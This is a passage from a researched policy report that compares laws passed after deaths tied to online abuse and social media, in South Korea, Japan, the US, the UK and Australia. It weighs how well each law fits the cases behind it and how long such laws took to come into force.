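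Critics had good reason to object to the bundling, because it made it hard for members to oppose the police powers without seeming to oppose the protection of girls like Amanda. Yet the police powers, the older half of the bill, may have fitted her case better than the new offence did. Blackmail and sharing a sexual image of a child were already crimes, and her abuser's main protection was that nobody knew who he was. He was a man in the Netherlands, and a Canadian jury convicted him in 2022. It remains unclear whether police needed weaker legal standards to find him sooner, or only more persistence and better help from abroad.

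### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korean lawmakers thought that limiting anonymity would reduce online abuse. After several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, the country began in 2007 to require identity checks on people posting to large websites, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012). The rule initially covered 37 major sites as well as government sites, according to APC, an association of digital rights groups. People could still post under a nickname, but the site had to keep their real identity on file for investigators.

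The actress Choi Jin-sil died by suicide in October 2008, after false rumours about her had spread online. In 2009 the government responded by extending its identity-check rule to every site with more than 100,000 visitors a day. But identity checks had not protected Choi. The biggest portals had already been using them for more than a year when she died, and police had traced one person suspected of spreading the rumours.

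According to Korean press reports, government figures showed that the share of abusive comments fell only slightly after the rule began. But Daegon Cho compared comments from before and after the rule and found less swearing and slander overall. Both findings could be true if the rule made some users more polite but did not deter the most abusive.

The rule also had serious side effects. Websites held the identity details of most of the population, and in July 2011 hackers stole data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and its sister network Cyworld. Korean sites also collected these details for their own purposes, so the rule was not responsible for all of the stolen data. Foreign services could avoid the rule. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), and YouTube disabled uploads for users whose country setting was Korea, but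 they could get around this by choosing another country.

South Korea's Constitutional Court ended the general real-name rule in August 2012 by a unanimous vote of eight judges. According to The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012), the judges found no evidence that the rule had achieved its aims and thought that it deterred people from expressing dissent. In 2022 the court voted five to four to keep a narrower version, which requires identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi Seok-jin's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

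After the singer Sulli died by suicide in October 2019, the portal Daum closed the comments under entertainment news, and its larger rival Naver did the same a few months later. No law required them to do this. Closing comments is close to a passive protection because it does not depend on each commenter fearing the police, although people can still post abuse elsewhere.

### Japan's tougher penalties

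Hana Kimura, a 22-year-old professional wrestler who appeared in the reality show *Terrace House*, died by suicide in May 2020 after heavy abuse on social media. Under the law at the time, two men who had posted insults each paid a fine of 9,000 yen, about $80.

In June 2022, Japan's parliament raised the maximum penalty for insult to a year in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen. It also extended the time limit for prosecution from one year to three, according to Asia News Network's *Japan toughens penalty for insult after suicide of reality TV star* (2022). The longer limit suits online abuse well, because it can take a victim many months to find out who is behind an anonymous account. Opposition parties secured a review by outside experts after three years to check whether the law was restricting free speech, according to The Diplomat (2022).

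The expert panel finished its work in February 2026, after hearing from Hana's mother, Kyoko Kimura, among others. According to *「侮辱罪の施行状況に関する刑事検討会」取りまとめ報告書* (Japan's Ministry of Justice, 2026), the panel concluded that the tougher penalties had had some effect, mainly by letting courts punish serious cases more appropriately. The ministry's case figures support that. Of the people sentenced for online insults alone between July 2022 and June 2025, 71 percent were fined at least 100,000 but less than 200,000 yen, more than ten times the old maximum. Courts rarely imposed prison sentences, and prosecutors dropped 54 percent of the online cases.

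There is much less evidence that the penalties deter anyone. Requests for help with online abuse were still increasing. Police recorded 393 insult cases in 2024, up from 95 in 2020, according to *警察における取組状況*, a presentation to the panel by Yamamoto, a police official. Much of that rise probably came from victims reporting more and police taking insults more seriously. Recorded online cases fell from 118 in the first half of 2024 to 82 in the first half of 2025, but the later figure is provisional and six months is too short to show a trend.

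Panel members raised an objection that applies directly to Kimura's death. They said the gravest distress often comes from a pile-on, in which many people each post something fairly mild, and a court can hardly hold one of them responsible for the total effect. The offence also covers only public insults, not direct messages. Members considered heavier penalties, a special offence for online abuse and a clearer exemption for comment on public affairs, but recommended none of these for now. Some worried that police were already pursuing legitimate comment, while others replied that they knew of no one wrongly convicted for it.

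Prosecuting the people who sent the insults also did not address the role of the programme that had made Kimura a target. In 2021 a Japanese broadcasting ethics body criticised Fuji Television for broadcasting an episode after its earlier streaming release had led to abuse and Kimura had harmed herself. Since April 2025 a separate law has required the largest platforms to respond promptly to removal requests, which may do more to limit mass abuse than fining a few of the participants.

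### What school anti-bullying laws did

Every American state now has a law on bullying in schools, and many of these laws also followed a death. Florida's is named after Jeffrey Johnston, a 15-year-old who died in 2005, and Massachusetts passed its law within months of Phoebe Prince's death in 2010. Unlike the laws on insults and harassment, these laws place duties on schools, which see children every day and can step in long before a crisis. Typically a school district must define bullying, train staff to notice it, encourage pupils to report it and discipline those responsible, according to *The Effect of Anti-Bullying Laws on Youth Suicides*, a conference paper.

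In *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers*, Rees, Sabia and Kumpas (2022) compared states that passed these laws at different times and found that the laws reduced bullying, depression and suicidal thoughts. The effects were largest among girls and among teenagers who were lesbian, gay, bisexual or unsure of their sexuality. The laws lowered the suicide rate among girls aged 14 to 18 by 13 to 16 percent.

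*Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality* (Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia, 2024) later found a similar result for overweight and obese teenagers, another group that bullies often single out. According to UMass Amherst, where Gyawali was a doctoral student, the laws cut suicide attempts by up to 19 percent, and these teenagers benefited most.

This is better evidence than exists for any of the four countries' laws on abusive speech, but it has weaknesses. Joseph Sabia worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. The data on bullying and suicidal thoughts come from pupils' own survey answers, and a new law may change what pupils are willing to call bullying. Suicide rates do not have that problem, but suicides among teenage girls are few in any one state, and a state that passes such a law may be improving its mental health services at the same time. The researchers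 checked for earlier trends and for effects where there should be none, and the results supported a causal reading.

The content of the law also seems to matter. The epidemiologist Mark Hatzenbuehler found less bullying, including cyberbullying, where the law described the banned behaviour, stated where it applied and required each district to adopt its own policy, according to the LGBTQ Institute's *Does Anti-Bullying Legislation Actually Work* (2015). These are correlations, but an inspector could check all three requirements on paper. Laws that specifically protect pupils from bullying over their sexual orientation are associated with fewer suicide attempts among all young people, according to the Williams Institute's *Sexual Orientation Enumeration in State Antibullying Statutes in the United States* (2019).

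School laws have also had less trouble in court, since they mostly impose duties on districts and do not threaten speakers with prison. In 2021 the US Supreme Court limited schools' power to punish what pupils post outside school, but said schools may still act on serious bullying.

School policies cover a narrow range of online abuse. They could not have helped Choi or Kimura, who were adults, and could have done little about a blackmailer in the Netherlands or a fake boyfriend that a neighbour had helped to create. Rehtaeh Parsons is the clearest case in which a policy might have helped, because many of the people tormenting her were other teenagers, whom a school could have identified and dealt with.

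## What have social media laws passed after teenagers' deaths achieved so far?

School anti-bullying laws rely on adults who see children every day. Britain and Australia have instead placed duties on the platforms, and the US Congress has debated doing the same since 2022. In Britain, the clearest measured effect so far is on pornography, which had little to do with the death most closely tied to the law. Australia's law has closed millions of accounts, but most children who used social media before it still do. In the US, juries have so far been a bigger threat to platforms than Congress has.

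### Three different chains

The deaths that bereaved parents cite came about in at least three quite different ways, but they are easy to treat as one problem because the parents often campaign together.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north-west London, died in November 2017. Her inquest in September 2022 heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions for more of this content. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from "depression and the negative effects of on-line content", and chose not to record a suicide. He concluded that the content, some of which algorithms had selected without her asking for it, contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". That phrase is close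 to the ordinary test of causation at an English inquest, and it means that the content was a real cause but not necessarily the only or main one.

Walker Montgomery, a 16-year-old from Mississippi, died by suicide in December 2022, hours after a scammer posing as a girl on Instagram blackmailed him. When a stranger reaches a child this way, through a private message, what the platform recommends to the child may not matter.

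Alexander Neville, a 14-year-old from California, died in 2020 after taking a pill that contained fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Snapchat had connected him with the seller, and the pill changed hands offline.

A rule that cleans up recommendations could have helped Molly, but would probably have done nothing for the two boys.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, after a campaign in which Molly Russell's father, Ian, was prominent. Its duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025. A service that children are likely to use must assess and reduce the risks it poses to them. The Act is strictest about pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service that allows such material must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep under-18s away from it. Age assurance means verifying or estimating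 a user's age, for example by checking a passport or analysing a selfie.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, has written codes on how to comply. Under these codes, services with risky recommendation systems should filter the most harmful material out of children's feeds. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The filter closely addresses the circumstances of Molly's death and protects users without requiring them to act, but deciding what to filter is difficult. Some of what Molly saw was bleak rather than explicit, and a Meta executive told the inquest that she considered many of the posts safe. A filter strict enough to catch such posts would also hide posts by people describing their recovery.

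Other parts of the Act deal with crime. Since March 2025, Ofcom has told many larger services, through its codes, to stop strangers from sending direct messages to children by default and to stop suggesting children as contacts. These measures target the first step of sexual extortion, contacting the child, but they depend on the platform knowing which users are children. Platforms must also assess the risk that people will use them to sell drugs and remove any offers they become aware of, but a dealer can open a new account in minutes.

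Ofcom's firmest results concern pornography. It reported in late 2025 that British visits to pornography sites had fallen by about a third since the age checks began. Meanwhile, daily use of VPN apps, which can make a British user appear to be abroad, rose from about 650,000 people to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 in November. Some people therefore probably kept visiting these sites through VPNs, and the totals don't separate children from adults.

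There is much less evidence about recommended self-harm content. The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity Molly's family set up, tested Instagram and TikTok between late 2024 and early 2025 with accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl. After an account had engaged with posts about suicide and depression, more than 95 percent of the videos recommended to it were harmful, according to the foundation. Meta disputed the findings. The foundation ran the test before the Act's duties to protect children took effect, so it is only a baseline. Repeating it with the same method would be a far better measure of whether the Act is protecting children like Molly than traffic to pornography sites.

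Molly's family spent years trying to get her data from the companies before the inquest could examine what she had seen. The Act now allows Ofcom to demand information about a dead child's use of a service if a coroner requests it. Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools Sweeney died in 2022, has campaigned for the law to go further. She does not know why he died and hoped to find out from his accounts, but parents had no right to see them, and companies may delete data before an inquest begins. A 2025 data law lets coroners have the records preserved through Ofcom. Roome argued that this would often happen too late, and in February 2026 the government said it would make preservation automatic.

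Access to data lets a coroner establish the chain of events that led to a child's death, although it does not protect children directly. Without it, lawmakers have to assume what caused the death, as they did after several of the suicides linked to online abuse.

Bereaved families disagree about whether to ban under-16s from social media. Roome supports a ban, while Ian Russell and his foundation have opposed one, arguing that the government should instead make the platforms safe.

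### Australia's minimum age

Australia chose to ban social media for children under 16. In 2024 News Corp's Australian newspapers ran a campaign based on families' stories, and a radio presenter started another, called 36 Months, to raise the usual minimum age from 13 to 16. Parents who spoke publicly included Emma Mason, whose 15-year-old daughter Matilda died in 2022 after years of bullying, and Wayne Holdsworth, whose son Mac died in 2023 after sexual extortion.

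Australia's Parliament passed the Social Media Minimum Age Act in November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The government based its case partly on a study it had commissioned. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions*, a journal editorial from February 2026, summarises the study, which found that 96 percent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, about 70 percent had seen harmful content and about 14 percent had experienced grooming behaviour.

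The law only partly fits the circumstances of the deaths. Mac Holdsworth was 17, so it would not have covered him. Bullies can move to messaging apps, which the law exempts. Molly Russell was 14 and would have lost her Instagram account, but the regulator's list of ten restricted platforms does not include Pinterest. The law restricts only accounts, and children can watch many videos on YouTube or TikTok without one.

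Australia's government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under its social media ban. Meta alone has now removed more than 1.5 million, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026). Yet surveys of children from the ban's first year find that most are still on the platforms.

The most detailed survey is *Early days, early insights* (2026) by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later.

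| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |

Account ownership had therefore fallen by about a fifth, but use had fallen very little. Both sets of figures can be right, because one child may have several accounts and can open another after losing one.

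Two smaller studies found much the same. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15 and 19 percent of the adolescents had used a fake account. Little seems to have changed by July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one.

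Most of the children who kept their accounts did so easily. When eSafety asked children why they still had accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and another 18 percent said it had estimated their age wrongly. More than a third had given their age as 16 or over, while fewer had used a VPN or had help from a parent.

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing had not changed. This finding does not support a minimum age, but it is only weak evidence against one, because the law had barely changed what children did and so could hardly have changed how they felt. The survey also had no comparison group, and eSafety concluded that the conditions for the law to work were not yet in place.

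Even so, fewer children believed that everyone else was on social media, which may matter because parents give the fear of being left out as a reason for allowing it. But the share of parents who did not know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent, and a child who is hiding an account may be slower to tell anyone about a blackmailer. Children were also playing online games and using messaging apps more often, though their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*).

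Australia's government has blamed the platforms. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, told Bloomberg that she expected court action over Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and the government has doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

### How accurate are age checks?

An age check can let in someone who is too young or shut out someone who is old enough. Document checks rarely make either mistake, but many 16-year-olds have no suitable document, so platforms tend to start by estimating age from a user's face or behaviour on the site.

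In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six systems that estimate age from photographs of faces. On one large set of visa photographs, the best system was wrong by 3.1 years on average, down from 4.3 years for the best system a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women and girls. Vendors report smaller errors for teenagers. Yoti, a British company, reports an average error of a little over a year for those aged 13 to 17.

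Even that is a large error when the cut-off is a single birthday. If a system is wrong by 1.3 years on average and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, about 38 percent of children aged 15 and a half would pass as 16 or older, as would about 18 percent of those aged 14 and a half. If the platform instead required an estimated age of 18, only 6 percent of the 15-and-a-half-year-olds would pass, but about 82 percent of people aged 16 and a half would be turned away and have to prove their age another way.

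No setting removes both errors, so regulators usually prefer a buffer followed by a document check for those near the line. The document check creates a store of sensitive records. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal an age decision. South Korea had a similar problem with stored identity data in 2011.

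Better age-estimation software would help Australia less than the surveys might suggest. Inaccurate estimates explain why some children still have accounts, but others have them because platforms never checked their age.

### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

An age limit makes most sense if social media harms teenagers in general. Filtering self-harm content can be justified by the weaker claim that such content is dangerous to some teenagers. Campaigners on both sides tend to conflate these claims, though the evidence for each is different.

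Most studies compare heavy users with light ones and usually find a small association with wellbeing. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated from surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others replied that this analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls. For girls' social media use, they put the correlation nearer 0.2, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation.

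Data collected just before the Australian ban falls in the same range. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 children with an average age of nearly 13. Having an account explained 1.7 percent of the variation in anxiety, and its link with depression was not statistically significant. The age at which a child first used social media explained the most variation, 5.1 percent for anxiety and 3.2 percent for depression, with earlier users doing worse. That pattern supports delaying access, but the survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether early use made children anxious or whether children who were already struggling started earlier. Three-quarters of the social media users planned to carry on after the ban.

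Experiments give better evidence of cause. As Facebook spread across American colleges in the mid-2000s, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it reached their college. In a very large trial, people paid to leave Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election saw their emotional state improve by about 0.06 standard deviations, and those paid to leave Instagram by about 0.04. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. Critics replied that he had mixed day-long breaks with breaks of several weeks, and that the longer ones did seem to help.

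An effect of 0.09 is negligible for a typical teenager but might matter across a whole population. If 10 percent of teenagers are above the threshold for depression and every teenager's score rises by 0.09 of a standard deviation, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.7 percent. Whether teenagers would change by that much is uncertain, because most of these experiments studied adults, and none could show what happens when a child's friends all leave together.

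The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) rejects a simple model based on screen time, and links the risk more closely to how vulnerable the teenager is and what the platform shows them. That is consistent with the inquest's account of Molly, who was already depressed and saw extreme content. A study of average effects could easily miss a death like hers, which is also weak evidence about the effect on the average child.

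None of this research is very relevant to cases involving extortion or drugs, where no one disputes that the blackmail or the fentanyl did harm. In those cases, the open question is what a platform could have done to prevent that harm.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022. Parents whose teenagers died, including Alexander Neville's mother, Amy, have lobbied for it since. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and the sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

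The central dispute is over KOSA's duty of care, which would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. Supporters argue that only the companies know what their designs do, and that a list of banned features would soon be out of date. Critics answer that nobody can predict which lawful posts will worsen a teenager's depression, so a cautious company would remove all discussion of depression, including support for people in trouble.

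The House wrote its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which also covers gaming, messaging and AI chatbots. It includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care, and would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the House passed it by 267 votes to 117. That was 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the expedited procedure.

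On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA, including its duty of care (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Whether a bill addresses the causes of these deaths depends at least as much on its list of harms as on the duty of care, which both sides treat as the main issue. Requiring "reasonable policies" from a platform may not differ greatly in practice from requiring "reasonable care". But the House bill leaves out the kind of harm in Molly Russell's case altogether.

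| Law or bill | Recommended self-harm content | Sexual extortion | Drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Feeds for under-18s should filter it out | Default settings should block strangers' messages | Platforms must assess the risk and remove offers |
| Minimum age (Australia) | Fewer personalised feeds, for under-16s only | Fewer accounts to target, for under-16s only | The same, with messaging apps exempt |
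| KOSA (US Senate) | Duty of care applies | Duty of care applies | Duty of care applies |
| KIDS Act (US House) | Not on the list of harms | Platforms must have reasonable policies | Platforms must have reasonable policies |

KOSA covers the most chains of events, but it leaves platforms and judges to work out what to do about them. Ofcom's rule on strangers' messages is narrower and much easier to check.

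The House and Senate had not settled their differences by early December 2026. Shortly before the autumn recess, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass KOSA without a formal vote. Representative Erin Houchin, who wants a minimum age of 16 for social media, was hoping to add an age limit to any compromise, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

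A narrower measure may have better prospects. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. The amendment would apply to some extortion cases but would not help families like the Russells or the Nevilles.

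### The First Amendment and the states

US courts can strike down a law passed by Congress if it violates the First Amendment, which protects the speech of minors as well as adults from government restriction. Judges first ask whether the law depends on what the speech says. If it does, they normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for the law and use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. Few laws pass this test. A law that regulates speech regardless of its content gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important aim and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. Laws that regulate only conduct face a far easier test.

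The quality of the scientific evidence can affect whether these laws survive in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had only studies showing small correlations. The research on social media is open to the same criticism. A rule against strangers messaging children would probably be easier to defend than a duty to prevent depression, because it would apply whatever the messages said.

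Two later Supreme Court rulings point in different directions. In 2024 the Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether this applies to a feed based only on the user's behaviour. In 2025 it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. That ruling concerned material that minors have no right to see, whereas most Instagram content is lawful for them.

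Mississippi's Walker Montgomery Protecting Children Online Act of 2024, named for a teenage victim, requires platforms to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let the state enforce it while a challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. Federal judges struck down parental consent laws in Arkansas and Ohio the same year. Mississippi's consent requirement is also poorly suited to preventing the kind of blackmail Montgomery faced, because many parents would consent to an account for a 16-year-old, and a boy with permission to use Instagram is as exposed to a blackmailer as one without it.

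California has focused on design. A 2024 law restricts "addictive feeds", which choose posts using data about the user, unless a parent agrees. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. A year later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 laws to protect children from technology, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). AB 1709, which also targets "addictive" features, came the same month.

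Opponents of such laws object that "addictive" has no settled meaning for a feed, and that choosing and arranging posts is speech. They also worry about privacy, because a platform has to find out which users are adults before it can treat minors differently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this concern about the House bill in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) and predicted that companies would use driving licences, passports and face scans to check ages.

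Limits on addictive design would partly address Molly's case, because a feed that keeps a depressed child scrolling also keeps showing harmful material. They would not have protected Walker Montgomery or Alexander Neville.

### Juries

Two juries found against platforms in March 2026 without relying on any new statute. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under a consumer protection law, after the state accused the company of misleading the public about the danger of child sexual exploitation on its services. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. blamed her depression on Instagram and YouTube, which she had used since primary school. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

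Neither case concerned a death, but K.G.M.'s was a test for thousands of similar claims, some from bereaved parents. Her lawyers challenged design features of the apps, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, to get around Section 230. A jury decides whether a particular product was a substantial cause of one person's injury, and does not have to decide whether social media harms teenagers on average. That is much closer to the question the coroner answered about Molly Russell.

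The verdicts have intensified the debate in Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell said in June that the House package would let companies get cases like these dismissed. Frank Pallone, who co-wrote the package, said it set only minimum requirements and let states pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care.

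## How long does it take from a death to a law in force, and does haste make laws worse?

For 15 laws on product safety, crime, online abuse and social media, the median gap between the death and enactment was 26 months, and the main duty typically took effect a year after that. Two unusual cases are Nova Scotia's Cyber-safety Act, which passed about a month after Rehtaeh Parsons died, and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which the US Congress has been debating since February 2022. The fastest laws did worst in court, but they also restricted speech or access to it, and 15 cases are too few to tell whether the speed or the restrictions mattered.

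### Fifteen laws

| Law | Death | Bill introduced | Enacted | Main duty in force | Months from death to enactment | Months from enactment to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product safety** | | | | | | |
| Pool drains (US) | Jun 2002 | Jul 2007 | Dec 2007 | Dec 2008 | 66 | 12 |
| Rear visibility (US) | Oct 2002 | Feb 2007 | Feb 2008 | May 2018 | 64 | 123 |
| Cribs (US) | May 1998 | Nov 2007 | Aug 2008 | Jun 2011 | 123 | 34 |
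| Kari's Law (US) | Dec 2013 | Jan 2017 | Feb 2018 | Feb 2020 | 50 | 24 |
| Reese's Law (US) | Dec 2020 | Sep 2021 | Aug 2022 | Mar 2024 | 20 | 19 |
| **Crime** | | | | | | |
| Megan's Law (US federal) | Jul 1994 | Jul 1995 | May 1996 | Sep 1997 | 22 | 16 |
| Adam Walsh Act (US) | Jul 1981 | Dec 2005 | Jul 2006 | Jul 2009 | 300 | 36 |
| Ryan Haight Act (US) | Feb 2001 | Jun 2008 | Oct 2008 | Apr 2009 | 92 | 6 |
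| FOSTA (US) | Dec 2016 | Apr 2017 | Apr 2018 | Apr 2018 | 16 | 0 |
| **Online abuse and social media** | | | | | | |
| Harassment law (Missouri) | Oct 2006 | Jan 2008 | Jun 2008 | Aug 2008 | 20 | 2 |
| Cyber-safety Act (Nova Scotia) | Apr 2013 | Apr 2013 | May 2013 | Aug 2013 | 1 | 3 |
| Bill C-13 (Canada) | Oct 2012 | Nov 2013 | Dec 2014 | Mar 2015 | 26 | 3 |
| Insult penalties (Japan) | May 2020 | Mar 2022 | Jun 2022 | Jul 2022 | 25 | 1 |
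| Online Safety Act (UK) | Nov 2017 | Mar 2022 | Oct 2023 | Jul 2025 | 71 | 21 |
| Walker Montgomery Act (Mississippi) | Dec 2022 | Feb 2024 | Apr 2024 | Jul 2024 | 16 | 3 |

Each interval counts calendar months, so it can be off by nearly a month. The introduction date is for the bill that passed, even if similar bills had failed before. The main duty is the one that most directly addresses the harm, and its date is when people had to comply. For cameras, that is when the requirement covered every new car, and for the two sex offender laws, it is the deadline Congress gave the states. Mississippi's law was due to take effect in July 2024, but judges blocked it for most of the following year.

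Which death to count from is sometimes debatable. FOSTA owed as much to living victims' lawsuits as to Desiree Robinson's murder. The table omits the dresser law and Australia's minimum age law because their campaigners had lost children in many separate incidents. It also omits the Take It Down Act because its best-known campaigner is alive.

| Type of law (median months) | Death to introduction | Introduction to enactment | Enactment to duty | Death to duty |
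|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety (5 laws) | 52 | 11 | 24 | 78 |
| Crime (4 laws) | 50 | 8.5 | 11 | 68 |
| Online abuse and social media (6 laws) | 14.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| All 15 | 22 | 9 | 12 | 39 |

The medians in a row do not add up, because a different law can sit in the middle each time.

Most of the delay came before anyone introduced the successful bill, and some of that time went to earlier attempts. According to APSP (2007), the pool industry's trade association, the Senate unanimously passed almost the same drain bill in 2006, but it narrowly failed in the House. Congress eventually enacted it as one title of a large energy bill. The Ryan Haight Act spent four months in Congress, or more than nine years counting from the first online pharmacy bill in August 1999.

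The federal victim-named laws in Fanarraga's larger list also show little sign of hurry. They took 286 days on average from introduction to enactment, compared with 213 days for all laws Congress passed over the same three decades. The quickest took 24 days and the slowest 697.

The time between enactment and compliance depends largely on what the law requires. A legislature can make an act a crime from the day the law is signed, but a product rule needs a test, and manufacturers need time to redesign. Congress told the road safety regulator to finish its rear visibility rule by February 2011. The agency missed the deadline, safety groups sued, and the agency issued the rule in 2014, giving carmakers four more years to phase it in. Pool owners had a "strict, one-year timeframe" (CPSC, 2008), which was possible because a drain cover standard already existed. The short deadline may have contributed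 to the faulty cover tests that came to light in 2011, though nobody seems to have shown that it did.

### Twenty-two days and twelve years

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. The Australian government introduced a bill on violent online material on 3 April, in the last sitting week before an election. Both houses passed it by the next day without a committee inquiry, and it took effect on 6 April, 22 days after the attack. The opposition criticised the drafting but voted for the bill.

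The Australian law requires online services to remove recordings of murder, terrorism and similar violence "expeditiously", and companies can be fined up to 10 percent of annual turnover if they don't. It addresses part of what happened, since Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. But Facebook was already trying to remove them and struggled to recognise altered copies. There seem to have been no prosecutions in the law's first two years.

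The other extreme is a rail safety rule. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train whose driver had been texting ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Positive train control, which stops a train automatically when the driver misses a signal, would have prevented the collision. Accident investigators had been urging something like it since 1970.

Congress acted almost as fast as Australia. President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days after the collision, which was possible because both chambers had already passed versions of it. The law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install the system. They had to develop equipment that worked across competing companies and obtain radio frequencies for it. Most were far from ready, so Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with extensions to 2020. The regulator announced completion on 29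 December 2020, more than 12 years after the collision.

While the railways were installing positive train control, a derailment in Philadelphia killed eight people in 2015 and another near DuPont, Washington, killed three in 2017. Investigators found that the system would have prevented both. Passing the law quickly did little for those passengers. The law's aim was sound, but Congress had set a deadline that most of the industry could not meet.

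### Bills that never pass

The table includes only laws that passed, so it leaves out the slowest cases, the bills that are still pending or have failed. Alexander Neville, whose mother has lobbied for KOSA, died in June 2020, so by December 2026 his family had waited 78 months. Megan Meier died in October 2006, and Congress has never passed the bill named after her, a wait of at least 242 months.

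Adding those two cases raises the median time from death to enactment from 26 months to 50. The jump is large partly because no law in the table falls between those values, but it still shows that the median depends heavily on which cases are included. Far more than two bills are missing, since only a few percent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law.

Leaving out bills that never became law affects judgements of quality as well as speed. A legislature may drop a bill because it is badly drafted, as may well have happened with the Meier bill. The laws that pass have therefore already been screened for quality to some extent, and nobody knows how the dropped bills would have performed.

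### Romano and Coffee

Most scholarly debate about hasty lawmaking concerns financial law, where market crashes rather than deaths prompt legislation. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that legislators in a crisis feel bound to act before anyone knows what caused it. They then take up proposals that advocates had ready for other problems, she argues, so the remedy fits the cause only by luck.

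Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies. It required independent audit committees and limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. According to Romano, little research supported either measure, and neither seems to have helped financial firms withstand the crisis of 2007–09. Such mistakes also take a long time to correct. Congress, for example, took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of the Act's audit requirements.

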